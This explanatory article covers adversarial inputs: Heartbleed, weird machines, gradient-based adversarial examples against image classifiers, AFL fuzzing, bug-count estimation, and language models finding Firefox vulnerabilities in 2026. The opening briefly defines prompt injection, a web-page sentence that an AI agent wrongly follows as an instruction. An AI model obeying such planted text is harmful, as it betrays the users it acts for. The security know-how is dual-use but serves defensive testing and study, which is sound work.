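# Adversarial inputs that exploit bugs in software and neural networks

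## Bugs, adversarial inputs and the search for them

An adversarial input is one found by searching for inputs that make a program or a neural network fail. Examples include a malformed network message that makes a server leak memory, a photograph with slightly altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels (an adversarial example), and a sentence in a web page that an AI agent wrongly follows as an instruction (prompt injection). Such inputs are usually rare among all the inputs a system could receive, so people can use the system for years without encountering one, though a person or program searching for them may find one within hours.

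### Bug, vulnerability and exploit

A bug is a difference between what a system does on some input and what its makers meant it to do. Dullien points out in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that nobody can define a software flaw without some idea of what the flawless version would have been.

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as the rule that only the right password unlocks a stored secret. Most bugs can't be used this way. Official definitions are often looser. The one from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, covers any conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy" (*Vulnerability*), which includes bad configuration and bad design as well as faulty code. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions (*vulnerability*),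 one of which is "The inability to withstand adversity."

An exploit is the input, or series of inputs, that turns a vulnerability into an effect the attacker wants.

Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in April 2014, was in OpenSSL, an open-source library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012) had specified a small addition to the encryption protocol, the "heartbeat", which lets one end of a connection check that the other end is still there. The sender transmits some content, a two-byte number giving the content's length, and random padding. The receiver must send back an exact copy of the content, but if the stated length is too large, it must silently discard the message.

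OpenSSL's code did not check that the length a client stated matched the data it sent. A client could send a few bytes and state a length of tens of thousands, and the server would send back those bytes along with whatever came after them in its memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption keys. The length was a two-byte number, which can go up to about 65,000, so the bug could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of memory to the other side (OpenSSL, 2014).

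The Heartbleed bug was a missing comparison, an error anyone could confirm against a written rule. It was a vulnerability because the leaked memory was private, and the exploit was a request with a false length. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues used the difference between bug and exploit to count vulnerable servers across the internet without taking private data. They sent a malformed heartbeat that a correct server had to reject. A faulty server replied with only random padding, which was enough to reveal the bug.

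They estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. The range is wide because many operators had patched before the first scan. They got the upper figure by assuming that every site supporting heartbeats on a known vulnerable type of web server had the bug, and the lower one by counting only the ones that also supported other features new in the same OpenSSL version. The code had been in public release for two years when two groups found the bug independently, less than two weeks apart.

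### Weird machines

The Heartbleed exploit is a single message, but other exploits are long and intricate, and the people who write them came to see them as programs. Such a program in effect runs on a "weird machine", which is the target itself once an attacker has pushed it outside the states its author planned for. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the phrase to a 2009 talk.

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) gives a good example. A program gets memory in blocks, and one widely used design keeps the free blocks in a chain, each holding the addresses of its neighbours. If a bug lets an attacker overwrite those addresses, the code that later updates the chain will write a value the attacker chose to a place the attacker chose. This write comes from ordinary bookkeeping code working on corrupted data, not from an instruction any programmer wrote for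 that purpose. An attacker who can trigger it repeatedly, along with a few similar effects, has something like an instruction set.

Dullien made the idea precise by describing the intended software as a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for how each input moves the machine from one state to another. The real program emulates that machine on a general-purpose processor, which has vastly more possible states. Dullien sorts the processor's states into sane states, which represent an intended state; transitory states, which occur midway through an intended step; and weird states, which are all the others. A program in a weird state can keep running, applying its usual operations to data they were never designed for, while each new input from the attacker selects the next operation. In this account, an exploit is a program for the weird machine that ends by violating a security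 property.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs and gives a secret to anyone who sends its password. Passwords and secrets are all 32-bit numbers. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess, so after $n$ attempts the chance of obtaining someone else's secret is at most $n/2^{32}$. Dullien then assumes an unusually strong attacker, who can halt the program once, at any moment, and flip any one bit of memory outside the processor's registers.

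Two versions of the server do the same job. One stores the pairs in linked lists, where each entry holds the address of the next. A single flipped bit in an address makes the server read its memory out of step, so that it reads one of the attacker's stored secrets as a password. The server's deletion routine then overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict, and the attacker sends that number to get the victim's secret. The other version keeps everything in a plain array and searches it from end to end each time, which is slower. Dullien argues that an attacker who can't flip bits could obtain anything from this version that the bit-flipper can, with at most 10,000 further requests. Those requests add at most $10{,}000/2^{32}$, or about two in a million, to the chance of success.

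This guarantee holds against a very strong attacker, but it covers only one bit flip on a toy computer. It also depends on a list of everything a flip can do. Dullien gives no written proof of that list, saying it is easy to verify by reading the code. For larger programs, Dullien expects that attackers with enough preparation time can exploit most memory-corruption bugs, and notes that experts have repeatedly dismissed bugs as harmless that attackers later used.

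### Classifiers and gradients

A neural network classifier is also a program, but its behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that no person chose. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (or three per pixel for a colour picture), and returns a probability for each possible label, such as 0.92 for cat and 0.05 for dog. It computes these probabilities through a series of layers. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a large table of weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The last layer converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one.

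Training sets the network's weights using a collection of examples, each a picture $x$ with its correct label $y$, and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. A common choice is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. This loss is 0 when $p=1$, about 0.7 when $p=0.5$ and about 4.6 when $p=0.01$. Lecture notes from MIT describe supervised learning as the search for weights $\theta$ that minimise $\text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$ over the examples.

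That search relies on the gradient. If one weight goes up a little while everything else stays fixed, the loss rises or falls at some rate, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}$ is the list of those rates, one for each weight. A training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Repeating this over a great many examples is, in essence, the whole of training. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the rates together, so the method stays practical even with billions of weights.

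The same calculation works with the weights fixed and the pixels free to vary. The gradient $\nabla_x\,\text{loss}$ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would increase or decrease the loss. Slides from a University of Pennsylvania lecture describe the attacker's problem as a search for a small change $\delta$ to the picture that makes $\text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible. Someone searching for crashes in ordinary software has no gradient to follow from a run that doesn't crash to one that does, because changing one byte of a file either crashes the program or doesn't.

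### Failure without a specification

OpenSSL broke a rule that anyone can look up, but no such rule exists for a cat classifier. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) contrasts verifying such a classifier with Alan Turing's early proof that a program for computing factorials was correct. Turing could compare the program with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, which is why people use a neural network to recognize one.

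Data takes the place of the definition. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, notes that the data can misrepresent the problem, and that a learning algorithm with no bugs can still produce a model that behaves badly. The training code and the trained weights are therefore separate places to look for faults. The training code is ordinary software, so a programmer can compare it with the algorithm it should carry out, but there is nothing comparable to check the weights against.

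*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes a further difficulty. Developers expect a trained model to be wrong now and then and judge it by its accuracy over a sample of examples, so one mislabelled photograph, unlike one leaked password, does not show that something has gone wrong.

The contrast with ordinary software is easy to exaggerate. Most programs have partial specifications at best, and Dullien blames many bugs on programmers working from specifications that are incomplete or don't exist. People can also state some properties of a classifier exactly without defining "cat", such as that a change too small to see should not alter the label.

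### The parts of a search

Every search for adversarial inputs has the same few parts, which Heartbleed can also illustrate. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015) describes how Böck rediscovered the bug a year after its disclosure by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures.

A search for bugs begins with choosing the *space of inputs*. Böck used variations on the first message a client sends when it opens an encrypted connection. Such spaces are far too large to try in full. There are about $10^{240}$ different messages of 100 bytes.

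The search also needs an *oracle*, a test that decides whether the system has failed on a given input. Software testers call the difficulty of finding good oracles the oracle problem, and *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews recent attempts to have language models supply them. The easiest oracle to use is a crash. Looking only for ordinary crashes would have missed Heartbleed, because an affected server normally reads the wrong memory, sends it and keeps running. Böck therefore built OpenSSL with Address Sanitizer, a tool that makes a program crash when it reads outside the memory it should be using. Address Sanitizer catches forbidden reads but, unlike a full specification, does not determine whether a permitted reply is correct. However, *Heartbleed found with american fuzzy lop (afl) and Address Sanitizer (ASan)* (Wheeler, 2015) explains that a fuzzer that works without the correct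 answers can try far more inputs than a tool that needs them.

*Feedback* is information from one input that helps choose the next. Böck's fuzzer recorded which paths through the code each input reached; for a neural network, the feedback can be the gradient. The *search* is the procedure that turns feedback into new inputs. Böck's search took about six hours to find the bug. Böck tried not to use any knowledge of Heartbleed, but did know that the version under test contained a serious bug, and thinks that the early 2014 version of the fuzzer probably could not have found the bug so easily.

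A *repair* follows the search. OpenSSL's developers added a check that discards any heartbeat whose stated length exceeds its content. A classifier has no equivalent line to correct, so its developers usually have to retrain it. Even a simple repair takes time to spread. Durumeric and colleagues found that the 500 most popular sites had all patched within 48 hours, but 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later.

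That 3% is an *estimate of what remains*, and it has its own error because a bug in the team's scanner recorded servers as safe when a test timed out. By comparing repeated scans, the team worked out that the scanner had missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers. Such a scan can count the machines that still have a known bug, but not undiscovered bugs. A *bound*, like Dullien's for the array server, is stronger because it is a proof that failures under stated circumstances are impossible or rarer than a given rate.

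### Threat models

Dullien's bound covers an attacker who can flip one bit, but not one who can flip two. Security claims always depend on such assumptions, which a threat model makes explicit by specifying what the attacker knows, may change and wants.

The threat model in OpenSSL's *Security Policy* is a list of exclusions. The project does not claim to protect against flaws in the processor or against attackers who physically induce faults in the machine or measure its power consumption. Heartbleed falls well within the model because its attacker is a stranger on the network who can send any bytes and wants to read the server's memory. The policy gives significant disclosure of server memory as an example of its highest severity level. Dullien's attacker, who flips bits, would mostly fall outside the model, since bits flip through faulty hardware or physical tampering. The project has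 also changed what it counts as a vulnerability. Before the policy included a threat model, the project sometimes issued official vulnerability numbers for kinds of attack that it now excludes.

In image classification a standard threat model gives the attacker complete knowledge of the network, weights included, and therefore the ability to compute gradients. The attacker may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, so that a picture $x$ can become any $x'$ with

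$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel } i,$$

and wants the network to give any wrong label. The budget also makes up for the missing specification. If $\varepsilon$ is so small that no person would see a different object, the original label remains correct for every permitted $x'$, and a changed answer counts as a failure without anyone having to define a cat.

Dullien chose an unrealistically powerful attacker because a system that withstands a strong attacker also withstands a weaker one. This reasoning applies to images too, if the weaker attacker can do nothing that the stronger one cannot. A classifier that resists an attacker who knows every weight will also resist one without that knowledge, given the same $\varepsilon$. But it may still fail against someone who knows nothing about the network and puts a sticker on the object, because a sticker changes a few pixels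 by far more than $\varepsilon$.

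## How the fuzzer AFL built valid JPEG files from the word "hello"

The word "fuzzing" comes from fuzz, a program that fed random characters to other programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace the program to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a dial-up line. Rain on the phone lines put stray characters into the commands. This was normal, but the characters also crashed several basic programs, which should not crash however odd their input is.

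The team then tested 88 UNIX utilities, including text editors, compilers and document formatters, on systems from several manufacturers. They fed each utility random streams of 1,000 to 100,000 characters, some of which included unprintable characters or the zero byte. A second program imitated a terminal so that the team could test interactive software, such as editors, in the same way. The criterion for failure was crude, because a program failed only if it crashed or hung and passed even if it gave a wrong answer.

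On the six systems that the team tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. The lowest figure, 12 of 49 programs, was for IBM's AIX, a commercial product that had been tested before release, but the team judged it as prone to these errors as the rest. One of the most common causes was code that stepped through an array without checking for its end. The same mistake had created one of the security holes that the Internet worm of 1988 used to spread. When Miller and others repeated the experiment about thirty years later, 12% of the utilities failed on Linux, 15% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD, for much the same reasons (Wilson, 2021, *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*).

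Random characters work well for testing programs that accept almost any text, but a program that expects a structured file rejects nearly all of them at the first check. A JPEG image has to begin with the byte values 255 and 216, which only one random file in 65,536 does, and the tables and markers that follow have to be consistent with one another. Only a file that passes those checks can reach almost all of a JPEG decoder's code, and so almost all of its bugs.

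### AFL's loop

American fuzzy lop, or AFL, is a fuzzer that Michał Zalewski wrote to get past such checks without any description of the file format. It does so by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. The procedure is short:

1. *Instrument the program.* While the target program compiles, AFL adds a few instructions to each basic block, a stretch of code that runs from start to end without branching. When the program runs, these instructions note which block is running and which one ran just before it.
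2. *Pick and mutate an input.* AFL takes a file from its queue, which at first holds only the files the user supplied. It flips some bits, overwrites a byte with a stock value, makes a stack of random changes, or splices two files together.
3. *Run the program* on the changed file.
4. *Compare the record* of block-to-block transitions with those of all earlier runs.
5. *Keep or discard.* If the run made a new transition, or made an old one a clearly different number of times, the file joins the queue. If the program crashed, AFL saves the file for a person to examine. It throws away the rest.
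6. *Repeat* from step 2, thousands of times a second if the program is fast.

Testers call such a transition an edge. Recording edges gives slightly more information than recording only which blocks ran. Suppose block A can lead to B and then C, or straight to C. If one input has already taken the route through B, a later input that goes straight from A to C runs no new blocks, but it does add a new edge.

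The loop is a simple genetic algorithm in which the queue is the population and new edges are the test of fitness. AFL keeps any file that makes the program do something no earlier file did, regardless of how close the file is to being valid.

### From "hello" to a picture

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*, Zalewski (2014) gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and used it to test djpeg, a program that decodes JPEG images. The decoder rejected the file immediately because its first two bytes were 104 and 101 (the letters "h" and "e") instead of 255 and 216.

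Within about a millisecond, AFL had tried a version whose first byte was 255. The decoder rejected this file too, but the program had taken a slightly different path. Code that checks for two particular bytes normally compares the first one and goes on to the second only if the first was right. When the first byte is 104, the program goes directly from the first comparison to the error message. When it is 255, the program goes on to the second comparison. AFL kept the file because no earlier run had made that transition.

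AFL then mutated that file, so it no longer had to get the first byte right by luck. One mutation set the second byte to 216, which gave the file a valid header. Instead of "Not a JPEG file", the decoder now reported that the file ended too early.

The saving is easy to calculate. Guessing two bytes together means searching up to $256^2 = 65{,}536$ combinations. If the program's path reveals when the first byte is right, 256 tries are enough for that byte and another 256 for the second, 512 in all. For $k$ bytes that the program checks one after another, the comparison is

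$$256^k \quad\text{against}\quad 256\,k.$$

Guessing ten bytes all at once could take about $10^{24}$ tries, while guessing them one at a time would take at most 2,560. AFL needs many more than 2,560 because it also wastes mutations on the wrong positions. But its work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the work of blind guessing multiplies by 256 with each step.

Over several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, AFL assembled the rest of the format piece by piece, including the tables that a JPEG file uses to compress its data. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, it produced its first complete image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. AFL added that file to its queue and soon produced a wide variety of other images.

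AFL contains no information about the JPEG format. The decoder's branches encode the format, and AFL uncovered it gradually by tracking which edges each input reached. Zalewski reports that the same method produces valid scripts when the target is the command interpreter bash, and GIF images when it is a GIF library. Edge coverage is much less informative than a neural network's gradient, because it shows that a change mattered but not which change to try next. Researchers have nevertheless adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks.

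Zalewski calls the experiment an extreme and not very practical example. People normally start AFL with a few real files and let it find the unusual features from there. *American fuzzy lop*, the tool's home page, lists bugs that users found this way in well over a hundred programs, including Firefox, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. Zalewski no longer updates AFL, and the page recommends AFL++, a version that other developers maintain.

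### Memory checkers

Coverage guides the search, but a fuzzer also needs an oracle, a way to tell when the program has gone wrong. Miller's team relied on crashes, which its own tests showed to be an unreliable sign. Some of the utilities tried to read from memory address zero, which is always a mistake. A Sun 4 workstation stopped the program immediately, but a VAX allowed the read, and the program continued with meaningless data until it crashed later. Stray writes were worse, because they could damage other data and cause trouble at an unpredictable time, or never.

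AddressSanitizer, which Böck used to rediscover Heartbleed, greatly reduces this reliance on luck. This compiler option adds a check before the program's reads and writes. Each check uses a separate map of memory that marks which bytes the program may currently use. AddressSanitizer leaves forbidden strips around each block of memory and marks a block as forbidden once the program releases it. A read that runs one byte past the end of a block lands in a strip, and the program stops with a report of the faulty line.

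The check misses a memory access that jumps over the strip and lands in another valid block. It also misses a decoder that handles memory correctly but gets every colour wrong. Testers can catch wrong colours by running a second decoder on the same file and comparing the pictures (differential testing).

### Where coverage gives no guidance

The JPEG header was easy for AFL to find because the decoder checked it one byte at a time. Zalewski gives a counterexample in which a program uses a single library call to compare part of the file with a 14-character password. AFL records the same edges whether none of the characters match or thirteen do, so it can't build up the password one character at a time and would have to guess it whole from $256^{14}$, or about $5 \times 10^{33}$, possibilities. For this reason, Zalewski did not expect AFL to invent PNG images from "hello" as it had JPEGs.

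Checksums cause the same trouble. A checksum is a number stored in a file and calculated from the file's other contents. A program discards the file if the two don't match, and nearly every mutation causes a mismatch. The usual remedy is to fuzz a build of the program with the checksum test removed, and GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* lists this among the first things to do. For long comparisons, AFL++ can record the two values that the program compared and copy the expected one into the file.

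Other bugs are in code the fuzzer reaches easily. GitHub's example is a function in a small web server that divides by a number derived from the client's request. One value in the request makes that number zero. The fuzzer had run the function 1,910 times without trying that value, and a coverage report would have shown the line as tested. Edge coverage also ignores order. If a program passes a file through a series of plug-ins that change shared data, running them in a different order may leave the program in a different state without adding an edge.

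Fuzzers miss some bugs because the inputs would be too large or the runs too long. AFL limits its inputs to 1 megabyte by default, but one bug in libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, needs an input of more than 2 gigabytes. Fuzzers also give each run little time, often a few milliseconds. A colleague of the GitHub post's author found a flaw in the PDF library Poppler that appears only after a counter has gone up about four billion times, which took 12 hours.

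### OSS-Fuzz

Google has offered free, continuous fuzzing to open-source projects since 2016. Its service, OSS-Fuzz, runs AFL++ and similar fuzzers with AddressSanitizer and related checkers. Five months after the launch, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported 10 trillion test inputs a day, 47 projects and just over 1,000 bugs. By May 2025, according to the project page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. GitHub's more recent count is over 1,300 projects.

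Since July 2026 the service has also sent some projects a proposed fix, which a Google AI agent writes and Google's engineers review. Kilian and Ingram (2026) say in *From Finding to Fixing* that the false-positive rate of the fuzzers' reports is near zero, whereas AI agents that only read code raise many false alarms. Every fuzzer report includes an input that makes the program fail, so a developer can check the report by running the program on that input.

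The totals are a poor measure of how thoroughly OSS-Fuzz tests any one project. To fuzz a library, someone has to write a harness, a small program that passes the generated bytes to particular functions, and the fuzzer never reaches code that no harness calls. The GitHub post reports 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the software that plays video on many Linux desktops, found after OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GStreamer had two active harnesses, which together covered about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139. Some enrolled projects fail to compile on the service and get no fuzzing, though their developers may believe their code is protected.

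Even OpenSSL's many harnesses missed a flaw that had probably been in the library for two decades (The Hacker News, 2024). Google found it only after having language models write additional harnesses, and said that none of the existing ones, all written by humans, could have exposed it. Harnesses also contain mistakes. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses that led to 53 proposed corrections and uncovered two hidden bugs, one a 25-year-old error that makes OpenSSL read too far into memory.

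### A run without crashes

A program may still contain bugs after a fuzzer with good harnesses has run for a week without a crash. Miller and colleagues wrote that they could not "even estimate" how many bugs remained in a program they had tested. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology to make at least part of that estimate.

An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest sorts them into species. If many of the species turned up only once, there are probably many more that the ecologist has not caught yet. If every species turned up dozens of times, few are likely to be missing. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. In the main example, a behaviour is the path an input takes through the code, together with whether the program crashed. If $f_1$ is the number of behaviours that occurred exactly once in $n$ inputs, the chance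 that the next input shows a new behaviour is about

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate. If the inputs are independent random draws from one source, any of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have come last. The last input showed something new exactly when its behaviour appears nowhere else in the sample. Since $f_1$ behaviours were seen only once, this is true of a share $f_1/n$ of the inputs.

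If five behaviours occurred exactly once in a run of 10 million inputs, the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is about 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million. A crash from an undiscovered bug would be a new behaviour if the oracle can detect it, so the chance of finding one with the next input is at most about 1 in 2 million.

The figure is a bound for only one input. Over $m$ further inputs, the bound is $m$ times as large, so after 2 million it reaches 1 and no longer excludes anything. A fuzzer that tries 1,400 inputs a second runs that many in 24 minutes.

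Böhme tested the idea by running AFL for a week on a version of djpeg, the decoder from the "hello" experiment. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 paths that only one input had taken. This gives an estimated chance of 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path, or about one new path every minute and a half. AFL's screen showed that 18 minutes had passed since the last new path, which could have persuaded a tester to stop. After 24 hours, the number of paths taken only once had fallen to 95, and the estimated chance had fallen to 8 in 10 million.

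A related formula estimates how many paths there are in total. It adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number already found, where $f_2$ counts the paths seen exactly twice. The total can be worked out from Böhme's figures at three points in the run:

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | about 6,400 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | about 5,200 |
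| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 |

After one day, AFL had found 98% of the paths it could ever find, according to the formula. By the end of the week, it had found more paths than the estimated total. Statisticians regard the formula's estimate as a lower bound. No input crashed the decoder during the week.

### Objections to the estimate

Böhme says that the estimated chance covers only inputs AFL can generate by mutating the given starting files. A fuzzer that stops at 1 megabyte has zero probability of finding the libxml2 bug that needs 2 gigabytes of input, so the bug would remain however low $f_1/n$ fell. Nor would a low $f_1/n$ rule out bugs in the 81% of GStreamer that its harnesses never reached. This objection is strongest in security, because an attacker chooses the inputs and doesn't have to draw them from the fuzzer's distribution.

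The argument for $f_1/n$ also assumed independent draws, but AFL's draws are not independent, because each file it keeps changes what it tries next. In the "hello" run, mutations had little chance of reaching the decoder's deeper code until AFL had the two header bytes, which made a whole region reachable at once. An estimate made just before then would have missed this jump. Böhme's djpeg run contains a similar one. After ten minutes AFL had executed 70.5% of the decoder's statements, and a related method forecast that this would reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. Böhme gives evidence that the bias is usually small. In tests on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in all, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the runs went on.

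The estimate also depends on what the tester counts. Miller's team found one bug in a Prolog interpreter that crashed the program in either of two places, depending on the machine, so a tester who counts crash locations could record it as two bugs. Two different bugs can also corrupt the same data and crash at the same line. The "paths" in Böhme's example are groups of similar paths, because AFL merges those that differ only slightly. A finer or coarser grouping would change $f_1$ and therefore the estimate.

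### The cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how adding machines affects the search for bugs, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines find the same known bugs in half the time. For example, 512 machines took less than a minute to find the bugs that one machine found in almost six hours. But each doubling of the machines added only roughly the same number of new bugs, so finding each further new bug required exponentially more machines.

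They explain this with a model. If one input in a million triggers a bug, finding it takes about a million inputs, and doubling the speed halves the time. But after a million inputs, the fuzzer has already found most bugs at least that common, and the next million mainly adds bugs up to twice as rare. If rare bugs are spread fairly evenly across orders of magnitude of rarity, each doubling of the inputs tested finds about the same number of new bugs.

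Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it rents a hundred times as many for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer in the same way would then need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more. At that rate, each new bug requires about two and a half times as many machines as the one before.

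The evidence is better for code coverage than for vulnerabilities. The main vulnerability count comes from simulated campaigns of one and eight minutes on a benchmark of 25 programs, each with at least one known flaw. Böhme and Falk estimated the results for hundreds of machines by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly. They point out that this makes their estimates of the resources needed too low, if anything. The curve isn't always smooth. In a three-month run on the XML library libxml2, coverage rose suddenly, and then a second, steeper phase began.

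The attacker in their example also has to use the same fuzzer. A new harness or search method changes the probability of finding each bug, so a bug that was practically out of reach may start to turn up often. The 20-year-old OpenSSL flaw was such a bug. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that in six months of 2026, Google's fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities in a JavaScript engine and its language-model system Big Sleep found 45 in the same engine, with an overlap of only 25%.

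## Vulnerabilities found by language models in Firefox and Chrome in 2026

Fuzzilli runs a JavaScript engine on huge numbers of generated programs, while Big Sleep reads the engine's source code, as a human security researcher would. A language model that works this way identifies code that might be wrong, writes an input that should make it fail, and runs the program on that input to check.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes such a system for the Firefox browser. Mozilla's engineers start many copies of a model on separate virtual machines and assign each one a single file. They essentially tell the model that this part of the code contains a bug and ask it to find the bug and build a test case. The model reads the code, identifies a suspected bug, then writes and runs a test meant to trigger it. If Firefox doesn't fail, the model can revise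 the test or drop the idea. Engineers compare reproducible failures with known bugs, then rate and fix the new ones.

Telling a model that a bug exists, when nobody knows whether one does, can lead it to make one up. Mozilla's earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, in which the models only read the code, produced too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. Running the test case spares engineers most of the work of checking false alarms, because they never see guesses that don't reproduce.

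Mozilla built this pipeline on top of its fuzzing systems, and both detect bugs mainly through crashes that AddressSanitizer reports. A fuzzer is guided only by whether an input reached a new edge, while a model can read the error message and work out which of its assumptions about the code was wrong. A model can also write the set-up that a test needs. To check how Firefox handles replies from a malicious name server (a computer that translates web addresses into numbers), the model intercepted the functions that look up addresses and supplied the replies itself. A fuzzer could have tested that code only if a person had first written the same set-up.

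### From 22 vulnerabilities to 271

The Firefox work began when researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce vulnerabilities already reported in old versions of Firefox. The model reproduced a high percentage of them, but some might have been in its training data, so the researchers had it search the current version for new ones. Within twenty minutes it had found a bug in which the JavaScript engine kept using memory after releasing it. By the time the researchers had validated and reported that bug, the model had produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

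Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla judged 22 of them to be vulnerabilities, 14 of high severity, and fixed them in Firefox 148. Most of the other 90 or so were not security bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send every crash without first checking whether it mattered for security, which helps explain the high proportion.

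Mozilla then built its own pipeline, and added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, when it got early access. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Normal behaviour such as web browsing is enough to trigger a high-severity bug. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require unusual steps from the victim, and a low-severity bug does little harm.

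In 2025 Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month. In April 2026 it fixed 423:

| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

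Each of the three middle rows shows a third of 111 bugs, because Mozilla says only that these bugs split roughly into thirds. On those figures, the pipeline accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Mozilla's older methods still found more bugs than Mozilla used to fix in a month from all sources.

The rise from 22 to 271 does not measure how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6, because the searches also differed. Anthropic ran the first search for two weeks. By April, Mozilla had a working pipeline and a large team, with more than 100 people contributing code to the effort.

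The official counts don't help much either. Software makers publish vulnerabilities under CVE numbers, the identifiers of an international catalogue. The Firefox 150 advisory has only 41, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out, because Mozilla put 316 bugs it had found internally under three numbers.

### A table with too many rows

One of the fixed bugs was in Firefox's code for laying out HTML tables. A table cell can span several rows, and the page's HTML specifies how many. Firefox stored that number in a 16-bit field, which can hold values up to 65,535, and reduced larger numbers to fit. But a value of zero means that the cell extends to the last row of its section of the table, so the browser has to work out the number from the table itself. Firefox did not apply the limit to that number, which was too large for the field in a table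 of more than 65,535 rows. Storing 65,536 in 16 bits normally leaves 0, so any code that later relied on the field would use the wrong number.

Fuzzers had missed this bug for years. Mozilla doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that a longer table adds no new edge, because the same code handles the third row and row 65,536. AFL also records roughly how often each edge ran, but it groups all counts of 128 or more together, so it can't distinguish 200 rows from 60,000. Coverage therefore doesn't guide it towards the longer table, just as it didn't guide it towards the 14-character password. To trigger the bug, the table must also contain a cell with the value zero. *From Coverage to Causes* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of coverage-guided fuzzers for JavaScript engines, which often ignore inputs that trigger a vulnerability but don't increase coverage.

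The same bug is much easier to notice by reading the code, which shows the width of the field, the limit and the special case. A reader can work out by reasoning alone that the special case bypasses the limit. The model wrote an extremely small test case.

A similar thing had happened in cJSON, a library for reading JSON. Google (2024) reports that a fuzzing harness written by a language model exposed a new vulnerability in one of the library's functions, which already had a harness written by human developers. The two harnesses could run the same lines of code with the program in different states.

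Mozilla published a somewhat arbitrary selection of a dozen of its bug reports. They include a 15-year-old bug, a 20-year-old bug and two that appear only when separate processes act with specific timing. In a conference talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith had said that fuzzing rarely finds such concurrency bugs.

### Why a severe bug is not yet an exploit

Firefox runs each website in a separate process inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions that limits the process's access to the rest of the computer. A privileged "parent" process does what the website processes may not, and exchanges messages with them. An attacker who exploits a bug in the JavaScript engine gains control of one sandboxed process. To get further, the attacker usually needs a second bug, in the parent process or the sandbox, and also has to defeat operating system protections such as the random placement of data in memory.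 A single high-severity bug is therefore usually not enough to compromise Firefox.

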